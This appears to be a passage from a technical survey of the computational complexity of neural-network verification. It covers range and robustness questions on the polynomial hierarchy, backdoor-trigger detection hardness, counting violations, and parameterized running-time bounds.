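Without the restriction to vulnerable inputs, the dual problem would be to find a network's highest output. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, study the closely related problem of finding both the lowest and the highest output. Their networks have inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, and the task is to find an interval whose ends are within δ of the lowest and highest outputs.

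For δ of ½ or more, no computation is necessary, because the answer "from ½ to ½" is always acceptable. For any smaller δ, the problem is provably both NP-hard and coNP-hard, for ReLU and many other activation functions. For ReLU, Wurm's network g gives a short proof of this, because its outputs are either all 0 or fill the range from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues also give an upper bound, assuming that inputs have finite precision, and call the problem "Δ₂-intermediate". They mean that it is at least as hard as everything in NP and coNP and no harder than Δ₂, which leaves a wide gap. They define Δ₂ as the set of problems in both Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ, whereas the usual Δ₂ᵖ is P^NP, which is contained in that set and may be smaller. Being hard for both NP and coNP is also a weaker condition than it sounds, since a single call to an NP solver answers both an NP question and its complement.

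Their own formula allows a more precise classification. They express "the range of f runs from a to b" as

∃x, y ∀z: f(x) = a and f(y) = b and a ≤ f(z) ≤ b

and observe that the quantifiers can change places because z does not depend on x or y. For the same reason, the formula splits into two separate conditions. The existence of x and y is an NP question, and the claim that no z gives a value outside the interval is a coNP question. Deciding whether a given interval is the exact range is therefore in DP, and two binary searches find the range in FP^NP.

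For ReLU networks, the DP bound is tight, because the network (2g₁ + g₂)/3 has outputs from 0 to ⅔ exactly when the first formula has a solution and the second has none. Recognizing the exact range of a network is therefore DP-complete, just like recognizing κ*, even though the range involves only one copy of the network and no perturbation.

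## Global questions that alternate quantifiers or count

The apparent alternation of quantifiers in the definition of κ* disappeared because thresholds are ordered. It remains in other global questions, such as whether a network has any robust input, or whether some patch of pixels forces the same answer on every image. These questions are on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, above local robustness and the global definitions considered so far. Counting questions, such as what share of the inputs is robust, are harder in a different way.

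### Reading the level from the quantifiers

Eduardo Sontag's *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985) concerns statements about real numbers that use only addition, comparison and rational constants. Variables may be multiplied only by constants. All the quantifiers come at the front, and neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind form a block. Sontag proved that, for each fixed number k of alternating blocks, deciding whether such a statement is true is complete for level k of the polynomial hierarchy. With two blocks, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the first block is "there exists" and Π₂ᵖ-complete if it is "for all".

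Ferrante and Rackoff (1975) showed in *A Decision Procedure for the First Order Theory of Real Addition* that a statement of this kind keeps its truth value when each quantifier ranges only over a suitable finite set of rational numbers. When the number of quantifier blocks is fixed, rational numbers of polynomial length are enough, for much the same reason that an unstable network always has a short counterexample. Quantifiers over real numbers therefore fit into classes defined by short strings of bits. Cucker and Koiran (1994) proved a related equivalence between quantifying over real numbers and quantifying over 0 and 1 in *Computing over the reals with addition and order*.

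Wurm's 2026 paper applies Sontag's theorem to networks. In the coNP proof for the doubled network, the unit values joined the inputs' "for all" block. They can join a "there exists" block in the same way, so unit values can always go in the same block as their input, and the network never adds an alternation. The number of quantifier blocks in the original question therefore gives an upper bound on its level in the polynomial hierarchy.

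We can think of the quantifiers as moves in a game. One player chooses the "there exists" values to make the statement true, and an opponent chooses the "for all" values to make it false. In "for all x, for all x′", the opponent makes both choices and learns nothing in between, so they can choose the pair in one move. This is why the usual global definitions have a single block of quantifiers. In "for all x, there exists x′", the opponent chooses x, and the other player sees it before choosing x′. To refute this statement, the opponent needs an x and a proof that no x′ works, which is itself a "for all" claim.

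For example, a two-class classifier with one input between 0 and 1 might change class at ¼ and again at ¾. Every input is then at most ¼ from a change of class, and the inputs 0, ½ and 1 are exactly ¼ away.

| Claim | Form | Upper bound | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input is robust | ∀x ∀x′ | coNP | false | false |
| Some input is not robust | ∃x ∃x′ | NP | true | true |
| Some input is robust | ∃x ∀x′ | Σ₂ᵖ | true | false |
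| No input is robust | ∀x ∃x′ | Π₂ᵖ | false | true |

Wurm calls the last claim universal vulnerability. Attacks on a classifier often succeed on every image tested, and this claim extends that finding from a sample to the whole domain. Each input may need its own change, unlike in the better-known "universal adversarial perturbation", where one fixed change fools most inputs.

Another of Wurm's alternating questions is whether a network's outputs reveal which of two groups an input came from. The outputs do not reveal the group if every input from either group has a partner in the other group whose output is within δ of its own. This condition has the form "for all, there exists", so it is in Π₂ᵖ. Wurm presents it as the tolerant version of non-interference, the coNP-complete requirement that the output not depend on secret inputs at all. The alternation arises because the partner can depend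 on the input. Tolerance alone does not add an alternation, since requiring any two inputs with the same public part to have outputs within δ of each other still takes only a single "for all".

### Whether a trigger patch exists

Wurm uses the backdoor question for a matching lower bound. In his version, the patch covers a fixed set of input coordinates, and each patched coordinate takes a value from a finite list. A trigger is a patch that forces the target class. The finite list keeps the description of a patch short, so the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ.

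The reduction starts from a standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. Let F be a 3-SAT formula with m clauses whose variables fall into two groups, u and v. The question is whether some choice of truth values for u leaves F with no solution, whatever values v takes. For

F = (u ∨ v) ∧ (u ∨ ¬v)

the answer is yes, because setting u to false leaves the contradictory clauses v and ¬v.

Wurm uses the clause-counting network M as the classifier's first score and fixes the second score at m − ½, so the second class wins when M is below that. The patch covers the inputs for u, its possible values are 0 and 1, and the target is the second class. If a patch leaves F with no solution, M never exceeds m − 1, so the second class always wins. If F still has a solution, the input that encodes it makes M equal to m, and the first class wins there. A trigger therefore exists exactly when the answer to the original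 question is yes. In the example, the patch 0 is a trigger because it keeps M at 1 or below, whereas the patch 1 makes M equal to 2 on every input.

This argument fails if the patch can contain any real number. At the value ½, M treats both a variable and its negation as false, so an attacker can avoid choosing a truth value. Wurm's counterexample is the single clause (u ∨ ¬u ∨ u), which is true for both values of u. Neither 0 nor 1 is a trigger, but the patch ½ makes M equal to 0 and so forces the target class. Wurm therefore leaves open whether the real-valued problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. He also suggests that in-between values explain why scanning tools that use gradient descent sometimes reconstruct "triggers" that nobody planted, though he does not test this.

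A small change to the network appears to close the gap. The argument is a derivation from Wurm's construction and not a published theorem. We make in-between values useless to the attacker by letting the first class win whenever the patch contains one:

- For each patched variable, the value of u is 0 up to ⅓, rises to 1 at ⅔ and stays there. The value of ¬u is 1 minus the value of u.
- The first score is the maximum of M and, for each patched coordinate p, the quantity m − ½ + (⅙ − |p − ½|).

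Let C be the modified classifier. The new quantity reaches m − ½ exactly when p is between ⅓ and ⅔, and ties go to the first class. A trigger must therefore keep every coordinate outside this interval, where each variable is fully true or fully false. The original proof then applies unchanged. Together with Wurm's upper bound, this makes the real-valued problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete too.

### Whether any input is robust

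Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, came to the question of whether robust inputs exist through a defence they call Counter-Attack. The defence runs an exact attack on each input it receives. If some change of at most ε alters the class, it flags the input and withholds the answer. An attacker who can change an input by at most ε cannot succeed, because any altered input with a new class is still within ε of the original, so the defence flags it.

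An attacker with a larger budget must find an ε-robust input with a different class. Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether such an input exists near a given point is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In their construction, each coordinate between 0 and 1 encodes two truth values. The half containing the coordinate gives the value of a u variable, and the quarter within that half gives the value of a v variable. A neighbourhood with a radius slightly above ¼, centred close to 0 or 1, stays within one half but reaches both of its quarters. The "there exists" player therefore fixes u, and the opponent can still choose v.

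This result assumes inputs of finite precision. ReLU networks are continuous and cannot jump from 0 to 1, but if μ is the smallest gap between two representable numbers, the function

(max(0, x) − max(0, x − μ))/μ

is 0 for x ≤ 0 and 1 for every representable x above 0. Marro and Lombardi's gadgets depend on this. Wurm's question about universal vulnerability allows all real inputs, and he leaves its hardness open.

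The classifier C also settles that question, again by a derivation that is not in the literature. The derivation adds one variable t to the v group and one clause, (t), to the formula, and m counts this clause too. It uses ε = ½ and the L∞ distance. The question is then whether some input whose v-coordinates, including t, all equal ½ is robust. Wurm's definition permits this restriction because the user describes the region of interest with linear inequalities and the perturbations may leave that region.

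1. Suppose that some truth values for u leave F with no solution. Put each u-coordinate at 2 for true and −1 for false. A change of ½ cannot alter any of these truth values, so M stays at or below m − 1 and the second class wins throughout the neighbourhood. This input is robust.
2. Conversely, suppose that an input is robust. Its neighbourhood contains an input of the second class: leave t at ½, so that the clause (t) contributes 0, and move any u-coordinate that lies between ⅓ and ⅔ out of that interval. The whole neighbourhood must then belong to the second class, including the robust input itself, so its own u-coordinates are all fully true or fully false. If F had a solution with these values, changes of at most ½ could move the v-coordinates to that solution and t to 1. M would reach m and the first class would win. So F has no such solution.

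Deciding whether some input is robust is therefore Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and deciding whether none is robust is Π₂ᵖ-complete. The restriction to ½ is not essential. If each v-coordinate first passes through a function that zigzags between 0 and 1, every neighbourhood contains both truth values, and the region can be an ordinary box. Wurm already describes certifying that a network is nowhere robust as harder than certifying local robustness. This follows from the reduction if the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, but not from his upper bound alone.

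### Choosing the weights

A developer wants to know whether a network can be made robust in the first place. Marro and Lombardi ask whether some valid set of parameters makes a given architecture robust at a given input x₀:

∃θ: θ is valid and, for all x within ε of x₀, class_θ(x) = class_θ(x₀)

(The printed definition has "implies" where the proof uses "and". With "implies", any invalid θ would be a solution.) Any polynomial-time test can define validity, for example a minimum accuracy on a set of labelled images. Without such a test the question would be trivial, since a network that ignores its input is robust everywhere.

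They prove that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for inputs of finite precision. In their reduction, the valid parameters θ are strings of zeros and ones that encode u, and the inputs around x₀ = (½, …, ½) encode v. For every θ, the network assigns x₀ to class 0, and it assigns another input to class 1 exactly when u and v solve F. The network is therefore robust at x₀ exactly when no v solves F for the chosen u.

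Attacking a network at one input is only NP-complete, and Marro and Lombardi offer this difference as a reason why researchers so often break new defences. The difference is at most part of the explanation, because the result is worst-case and real training does not restrict parameters to two values. The extra level does not depend on the number of inputs, since requiring robustness at all inputs gives "there exists θ, for all x, for all x′", which still has only two quantifier blocks.

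The rule about blocks no longer applies when the weights can be arbitrary real numbers. Fixed weights multiply the inputs by constants, but unknown weights create products of variables, which Sontag's theorem does not cover. Wurm shows that these products matter even in networks whose units only add, without any ReLU. Suppose the network uses the same weight q twice, to multiply the constant 1 and a value a. Requiring the results, q and qa, to equal b and 1 respectively forces ab = 1. Together with addition, such constraints can express any system of polynomial equations.

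Deciding whether some fault in the weights, combined with some input, can produce a forbidden output is ∃ℝ-complete, even if each weight can deviate only by a tiny amount. The question has a single block of existential quantifiers, "there exists θ, there exists x", but nobody knows whether it lies in the polynomial hierarchy. The proof needs a weight that the network uses twice, as convolutional layers do, and Wurm leaves open the case where the network uses each weight only once. If the weights come from a finite list, a choice of weights is a short string, so repairing a network by changing a few of its weights is in Σ₂ᵖ.

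### Why more solver calls do not help

Binary search does not help with trigger patches, because a failed check may rule out only the patch tested. A patch of nine black-or-white pixels has 512 versions, so a verifier could test them all. With 256 grey levels, the patch has 2⁷² versions (about 5 × 10²¹).

A failed check yields an input that the patch does not control, and a smarter search can use that input to rule out every other patch that fails on it. In each round, an NP solver looks for a patch that works on all the inputs collected so far, and a robustness verifier then checks whether it works on the rest. This search may finish quickly on a particular network, but if it always finished within polynomially many rounds, trigger detection would be in P^NP.

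Trigger detection is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so if a polynomial-time method could decide it with calls to an NP solver, every "exists–for all" question would be in P^NP. So would every "for all–exists" question, since we only need to swap "yes" and "no" at the end. We could then rewrite either form as the other. A question of the form "exists–for all–exists" contains a "for all–exists" question, and rewriting that part gives "exists–exists–for all", which has only two blocks. Repeating this step would bring every level of the polynomial hierarchy down to P^NP. Theorists do not expect this collapse, so they do not expect any method with polynomially many calls to find every trigger. Wurm notes that practical scanners such as Neural Cleanse search for candidate triggers heuristically.

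His result concerns the hardest networks. It neither implies nor follows from a 2022 result by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, who proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect.

### When the global question is easier

Some questions alternate quantifiers in their local version but not in their global one. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied explanations of classifiers on binary strings. A set of features is sufficient for an input x if every input that agrees with x on those features gets the same output as x. It is globally sufficient if it is sufficient for every x. Smaller sets make better explanations, so the question is whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists.

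If a classifier outputs the majority value of five features, any three features are sufficient to explain its output on 11111, so this input has ten smallest explanations. With n features, there can be about 2ⁿ/√n. For ReLU networks, checking one candidate is coNP-complete, and searching over candidates makes the local question Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

The global question also has the form "there exists a set such that, for all inputs", but Bassan and colleagues prove that there is only one minimal set. We say a feature matters if flipping it alone changes the output for at least one input. A globally sufficient set must contain every feature that matters, and those features are enough because we can change the remaining ones one at a time without changing the output. To prove that the minimal set has more than k features, we list k + 1 features and, for each, an input where flipping it changes the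 output. The question is therefore in coNP, and we can find the whole set with one verifier call per feature.

| Question about a ReLU network | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature redundant? | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
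| Is this feature necessary? | P | coNP-complete |
| What share of the completions keeps the prediction? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Here a feature is redundant if no minimal sufficient set contains it, and necessary if every sufficient set contains it. Whether the global version of a question is easier than the local one also depends on the model. For a linear classifier, a smallest sufficient set is easy to find for one input, but the global version is coNP-complete. For a neural network, the global answer is easier to compute but may not be very informative, because it includes every feature that matters for at least one input. For an image classifier, that could be nearly every pixel.

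### Counting violations

#P, in the last row of the table, is the class of problems that count how many candidates pass a quick test, such as how many assignments solve a 3-SAT formula. The corresponding yes-or-no class is PP, which contains questions such as whether at least half of all assignments solve the formula. PP contains NP and coNP. By a theorem that Seinosuke Toda published in 1991, a polynomial-time algorithm that can call a #P counter can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

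Counting the inputs that violate a property can be more informative than asking whether one exists. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, cite a finding that a well-trained image classifier failed the strict local test around more than 90% of images, for changes of at most 2/255 per pixel. They propose requiring only that the share of bad inputs in a neighbourhood stay below a chosen limit. Deciding whether the share is below the limit is PP-complete, and computing it exactly is #P-hard. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, proved that counting the inputs that violate a safety property is #P-complete. Wurm's 2026 paper describes the counting versions of its problems as unstudied, but Marzari and Corsi's result covers one of them, the counting version of reachability.

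The hardness comes from the clause-counting network. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the number of inputs at which M equals m is the number of solutions of the formula. Going from one input to all inputs again leaves the complexity class unchanged, because we can count the pairs of nearby inputs that violate output stability as violations of a single property of the doubled network.

Estimating a share is much easier than computing it exactly. About 10,000 random inputs are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however large the network is. The PP-complete cases are those in which the share is extremely close to the limit. But robustness requires the share to be zero, and sampling cannot establish that, because it would almost certainly miss a single bad input among 2³⁰⁰.

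### Counting robust inputs

Computing the share of inputs that are robust is harder, because deciding whether a single input is robust is already a "for all" question. Sampling can still estimate this share, but it requires running a robustness verifier on each sampled input instead of just running the network.

The classifier C shows that the nesting matters for exact counts. If we restrict its u-coordinates to −1 and 2 and fix the others at ½, the robust inputs correspond one-to-one to the truth assignments to u that leave F with no solution. Counting these inputs is complete for #·coNP, which contains #P and is presumably larger. But Toda and Osamu Watanabe proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute any such nested count with one call to a #P counter.

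Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, studied an average instead of a share. Their inputs are black-and-white images, and an image's robustness is the smallest number of pixel flips that changes its class. For Boolean functions, comparing this number with a given limit is coNP-complete for one image, and comparing its average over all images of one class with a limit is PP-hard. The PP-hardness proof adds a variable to a formula and requires that variable to be true, so flipping it always changes a "yes" to a "no". Every "yes" input then has robustness 1, and the sum of these values is the number of solutions. The nearest change is trivial to find in these instances, so the hardness comes entirely from the counting.

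Shi and colleagues nevertheless computed the average exactly for small networks with step units in place of ReLUs. They translated each network into a type of logical circuit that makes counting easy, although the translation can take exponential time. Two networks with the same architecture, trained to tell a handwritten 1 from a 2, had accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. Their average robustness was 11.77 and 3.62 pixels over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, but 4.47 and 2.61 pixels over the test images. Nearly all possible images look like noise, and for both networks the average over them overstated how many pixel changes the network could tolerate on real digits.

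## Running-time bounds by number of units, dimension and depth

Two coNP-complete problems can take very different amounts of time to solve, because a reduction between them may lengthen the instance. The doubled network is about twice as large as the original, so if an algorithm's running time is exponential in the number of units, the doubling roughly squares it. To compare local and global robustness more finely, we can count the cases an exact algorithm examines and ask how many a better algorithm could skip.

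### Activation patterns

We call a unit undecided if it is on for some inputs in the region and off for others. Only undecided units add cases, because every other unit is linear throughout the region. With k undecided units, there are at most 2ᵏ activation patterns. The doubled network has 2k undecided units and so up to 2²ᵏ patterns, which is the doubled exponent that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out.

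The size of the region can matter even more than the second copy. Suppose the absolute values of a first-layer unit's weights add up to 20, and its weighted sum z is 3 at the input x₀. If no coordinate changes by more than 0.1, z changes by at most 2, so it stays between 1 and 5 and the unit is on throughout the neighbourhood. Over the whole unit cube, z varies by 20, so the unit is undecided unless its bias keeps z on one side of 0.

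The table below shows the two effects separately for a hypothetical network with 100 units, of which 10 are undecided in a small ball and all are undecided on the whole domain.

| Region | Copies | Undecided units | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| small ball | 1 | 10 | 2¹⁰, about 1,000 |
| small ball | 2 | 20 | 2²⁰, about a million |
| whole domain | 1 | 100 | 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰ |
| whole domain | 2 | 200 | 2²⁰⁰, about 10⁶⁰ |

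Here the second copy doubles the exponent, while the larger region multiplies it by ten. A global question that needs only one copy, such as plain classification robustness, can therefore still take far longer to answer than a typical local query.

The last row overstates the work because the two inputs are close together. With ε = 0.1, the unit above can be on in one copy and off in the other only if z is within 2 of 0. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen look for such dependencies and add them to their program. In one of their examples, the network has 16 input pixels and six hidden units, and the perturbation blackens one pixel. Three of the units do not depend on that pixel, so each has the same state in both copies. Each of the other three can change in only one direction, which rules out one of its four combinations of states. This leaves at most 2³ · 3³ = 216 combinations, compared with 4,096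 for two unrelated copies and 64 for a single copy.

If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm can decide either local robustness or output stability in time 2^o(k) for networks with k units, where o(k) stands for any quantity that grows more slowly than k, such as √k. The hypothesis rules out a running time of 2^o(n) for 3-SAT with n variables and, by a standard result, 2^o(m) for 3-SAT with m clauses. The clause-counting network M has 4n + 2m hidden units, which is at most 14m because m clauses mention at most 3m variables. A 2^o(k) algorithm for either problem would therefore solve 3-SAT in time 2^o(m). Running times of 2ᵏ and 2²ᵏ are both compatible with this bound, so it does not show that the global question takes longer.

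### Linear regions

When a network has few inputs, most of its activation patterns never occur. With two inputs, each first-layer unit switches on or off along a line. A hundred such units have 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns, but a hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions. In general, n such units divide a d-dimensional input space into O(nᵈ) regions when d is fixed.

Froese and colleagues use this fact in an exact algorithm. They count the output as a layer, so a network with ℓ layers has ℓ − 1 hidden ones. The algorithm works as follows:

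1. Divide the input space along the boundaries of the first hidden layer's units and list the regions.
2. Within each region, the weighted sums of the next layer are linear, so the boundaries of its units are flat there. Divide the region along them.
3. Repeat this for every hidden layer, discarding regions that have no interior, and then solve a linear program on each remaining region.

Each hidden layer multiplies the number of regions by at most O(nᵈ), where n is now the number of units per layer. The total is therefore O(n^((ℓ−1)d)), and the running time is this total times a polynomial in N, the length of the network's description. The collision-avoidance networks mentioned at the start have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. Fifty units divide a five-dimensional space into at most about 2.4 million regions, so six layers give at most about 2 · 10³⁸ regions, which is far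 fewer than the 10⁹⁰ patterns but still far too many to list. For image classifiers with hundreds of inputs, counting regions instead of patterns often doesn't help, since all of a layer's patterns can occur when it has no more units than inputs.

Output stability compares two inputs that may lie in different regions, so the straightforward algorithm goes through pairs of regions. This squares the count to n^(2(ℓ−1)d), as if the input dimension were doubled. The Lipschitz constant is a global property, but it depends only on the steepest region, so listing the regions once is enough to compute it.

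Checking output stability doesn't always require comparing every pair of pieces either. Suppose the network has one input and one output, and its graph consists of R straight pieces. For any two pieces, the largest change in output occurs at a corner of the set of allowed pairs (x, x′). At a corner, either both inputs are breakpoints (counting the ends of the domain), or one is a breakpoint and the other is exactly ε away. We can check all these candidates in one sweep from left to right, keeping track of which breakpoints within ε of the current one have the highest and lowest outputs. This takes time proportional to R rather than R².

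### Few inputs

For a fixed depth and a fixed d, the time n^((ℓ−1)d) is polynomial, but the exponent grows with d. A much better running time would be f(d) · Nᶜ, where f is any function and the exponent c is the same for every d. Problems that can be solved in such a time are called fixed-parameter tractable. For N = 1,000 and d = 10, a running time of 2ᵈ · N² is about a billion steps, while Nᵈ is 10³⁰.

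The W-hierarchy is a series of classes W[1], W[2], ..., whose hardest problems presumably have no fixed-parameter algorithm. A standard W[1]-hard problem is to decide whether a graph contains k nodes all joined to one another, with k as the parameter. Trying every set of k nodes in a graph with n nodes takes about nᵏ steps, and no algorithm takes only f(k) · n^o(k) steps if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The higher levels are defined by the problem of satisfying a logical circuit by setting exactly k inputs to true. The level is the largest number of gates with three or more inputs on any path through the circuit.

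To prove hardness in d, we need a reduction that produces networks with few inputs. The network M is unsuitable because it has one input for each variable. Froese and colleagues' network of node and edge gadgets has one input per colour, so d is the number of nodes we are looking for. They conclude that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output is W[1]-hard in d, and that under the Exponential Time Hypothesis no algorithm can decide this in time f(d) · N^o(d). Both results also hold for output stability, because the earlier proof that stability is hard with one hidden layer uses the same network.

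These bounds also apply to local robustness, even for tiny neighbourhoods. Froese and colleagues add one input and use it to remove all the biases. The new network, like the graph-splitting network φ, is then positive arbitrarily close to the origin if it is positive anywhere.

Every further hidden layer raises the level by one: with ℓ layers, the problem is W[ℓ−1]-hard. Consider the formula

(z₁ ∨ z₄) ∧ (z₂ ∨ z₃)

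and ask whether it can be true when exactly two variables are. The network has two inputs, which give the numbers of the true variables. The first hidden layer has a spike for each variable, centred on that variable's number. The second adds up the spikes in each bracket and caps the sum at 1. The output is the sum of the brackets minus 1. The input (1, 3) makes both brackets 1 and the output 1, whereas (1, 4) makes only the first bracket 1 and the output 0. A formula with a thousand variables would still need only two inputs, and formulas with more alternations between "and" and "or" need correspondingly more layers.

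### Many layers

Reducing the number of inputs to one doesn't make the problem easier if the network can be deep. Froese and colleagues encode the indices of several variables as the digits of a single input. With ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, the input 472 stands for variables 4, 7 and 2. The first hidden layer counts how many of the thresholds 100, 200, …, 900 the input has reached, which gives 4. The network then subtracts 400 and finds the 7 in the next layer and the 2 in the one after that. Since ReLU networks compute continuous functions, each count rises along a short ramp that ends at the threshold, but it is exact when the input is a whole number.

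Deciding whether a network with a single input ever has a positive output is therefore NP-hard. With the number of layers ℓ as the parameter, the problem is W[t]-hard for every t ≥ 1, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis rules out a running time of f(ℓ) · N^o(ℓ).

Froese and colleagues also rule out an algorithm whose exponent is the sum of ℓ and d instead of their product, by splitting the digits among several inputs. They encode k variable numbers in about √k inputs with about √k digits each, and extracting the digits takes about √k layers. The sum ℓ + d is then proportional to √k, so a running time of N^(ℓ+d) would be fast enough to contradict the hypothesis.

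### The gap between d and 2d

These bounds leave little room for improving on enumeration, but they do not separate global from local robustness.

| Question | Time for enumeration, up to a polynomial factor | Time ruled out for every fixed ℓ ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | n^((ℓ−1)d) | f(d) · N^o(d) |
| Lipschitz bound, one output | n^((ℓ−1)d) | f(d) · N^o(d) |
| Output stability | n^(2(ℓ−1)d) | f(d) · N^o(d) |

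The bounds in the last column rule out exponents such as √d, but not d/2, d or 2d. Froese and colleagues leave open whether the problems they study can be solved in time n^(cd) with c below 1. The best exponent is therefore unknown even for local robustness, and their bounds do not prove a gap between local and global robustness.

The difference between d and 2d would be very large in practice. With five inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, there are up to 79 million regions and about 6 · 10¹⁵ pairs of regions. At a billion cases per second, checking every region would take less than a tenth of a second, while checking every pair would take about 73 days.

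A problem that compares two inputs can still be fixed-parameter tractable in the input dimension d. One example is deciding whether a ReLU layer is injective, meaning that no two different inputs give the same output. Froese, Grillo and Skutella proved that this problem is coNP-complete but can be solved in (d + 1)ᵈ steps times a polynomial. A layer fails to be injective exactly when, in some region of inputs, the weight vectors of the active units do not span the input space.

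Their algorithm searches for such a region by switching units on one at a time. If the units that could still add a new direction can all be off at once, it has found a violation. Otherwise, at least one of them is on at every point, and by Helly's theorem this is already true of some d + 1 of them. The algorithm tries switching on each of these d + 1 units in turn. Each choice adds a new direction, so it makes at most d choices in a row. With five inputs, there are at most 6⁵ = 7,776 branches, however many units the layer has. Froese and colleagues show that injectivity becomes W[1]-hard with two hidden layers, so this advantage disappears in deeper networks.

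### Input-convex networks

An input-convex network has no negative weights after the first layer, so its output is a convex function of its d inputs. Its lowest value over a box is easy to find, and its highest value is at one of the box's 2ᵈ corners. We can therefore decide local robustness by computing the output at every corner to find the highest value, then comparing the highest and lowest values with the value at x₀. This takes 2ᵈ times a polynomial, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d. It remains coNP-complete when d is unlimited. For example, Soltanalian points out that an input-convex network can compute the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges of a graph, and that the highest value of this sum on the unit cube is the largest number of edges that can be cut by splitting the nodes into two sets.

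Froese and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant for the L∞ distance can also be computed in 2ᵈ times polynomial time, where d is the number of inputs. Once the sign of each coefficient is fixed, the steepness is an ordinary sum instead of a sum of absolute values, so linear programming can maximize it. The algorithm tries all 2ᵈ combinations of signs, or 1,024 for ten inputs.

This advantage disappears under Euclidean distance. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) proved in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* that computing the Lipschitz constant is then W[1]-hard in d, even with one hidden layer, and that enumerating the regions is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Their proof covers the L_p distance for every rational p strictly between 1 and infinity. However, fixed-parameter algorithms can approximate the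 constant to within any fixed relative error.

The bound for output stability depends on the domain. Suppose first that the inputs range over all real numbers. A convex function never falls below the extension of any of its linear pieces, so if we start on the steepest piece and move every coordinate by ε in its uphill direction, the output rises by at least Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant. It can't rise by more, so stability holds exactly when Lε ≤ δ, and we can again decide it in time 2ᵈ times a polynomial.

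On a bounded domain, output stability is harder than local robustness for these networks, assuming that W[1]-hard problems have no fixed-parameter algorithm. The argument adapts Froese and colleagues' graph network and is not a published theorem. Set ε = 1 and add an input y that ranges only from 0 to 1. For each node label p, use the two units

max(0, x − p + Ky) and max(0, p − x + Ky)

where K is a large number and x is the input for that node's colour. When y rises from 0 to 1, the sum of the two units rises by K if x is far from p and by 2K if x equals p. The increase therefore has a spike at p, even though both output weights are positive. Each edge gets a similar pair of units, with the sum of two inputs in place of x.

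Let S be the number of nodes and edges in the graph, and T the number of gadgets that have to peak together. Raising y changes the output by K(S + T) if the required set of nodes exists, and by at most K(S + T − 1) otherwise. The other inputs can move by up to 1 at the same time, but this adds less than K/2 if the labels are spaced far enough apart and K is large enough. So the network is stable with δ = K(S + T − ½) exactly when the set does not exist. The network has only one more input than there are colours.

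For input-convex networks, local robustness and output stability are both coNP-complete, but local robustness is fixed-parameter tractable in d while output stability is W[1]-hard. The argument depends on an input whose range is no wider than ε. It does not extend to general networks, for which local robustness is also W[1]-hard.

### Random noise on the weights

Soltanalian's theorem, mentioned at the start, shows that adding random noise to the weights does not make verification easy in general. The noise is Gaussian, and he clips and rounds the noisy weights. The theorem already holds when the standard deviation is 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, for networks with one hidden layer and original weights between −1 and 1. It assumes that randomized algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time with a small chance of error.

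A reduction works under this noise only if the "yes" and "no" cases are far apart. In the network M they differ by a single clause, and the combined noise on a large network would exceed that difference. Soltanalian therefore starts from formulas in which either all m clauses can be true together or every assignment makes at least a tenth of them false. Telling these cases apart is still NP-hard. The highest output of his network is a third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. This is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between them has a margin of m/60 on each side. The effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at this noise level the chance that it changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for 64 clauses.

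His theorem concerns a limit on the output over a box, which is a local query. A short derivation from his formulas extends it to output stability at half the noise level. Without noise, the network's lowest value on the cube is −m/6, at the centre, for every formula, so the largest difference between two outputs determines the highest output. Noise can shift both the highest and lowest outputs, so the margin has to cover twice the shift.

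Soltanalian notes that fast algorithms may still exist when the number of inputs is fixed or when few units are undecided. Wurm compares random noise with deviations that an adversary chooses, which make verification ∃ℝ-complete.

### Narrow networks applied repeatedly

Verification can be hard even when every layer is narrow. A layer of four units has at most 16 activation patterns, but a network with h such layers can have 16ʰ. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved that, for networks with four inputs and at most four units per layer, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given box leads to an output in another given box.

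They also study what happens when the same network is applied again and again to its own output, as when a controller acts on a system at every time step. The question is now whether some starting point in one box reaches the other box within a given number of steps. How hard this is depends on how the problem states the limit:

| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
| written in unary, so that 1,000 steps take 1,000 symbols | NP-complete |
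| written in binary, so that 1,000 steps take 10 digits | NEXP-complete |
| none | undecidable |

NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which proofs may be exponentially long. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every network.

In the proof, the network simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Two of the four coordinates store the tape, each as a base-4 number with the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. The string 101, for example, becomes 0.313. A gap separates numbers that start with 1 from those that start with 3, so a continuous function can read the first digit.

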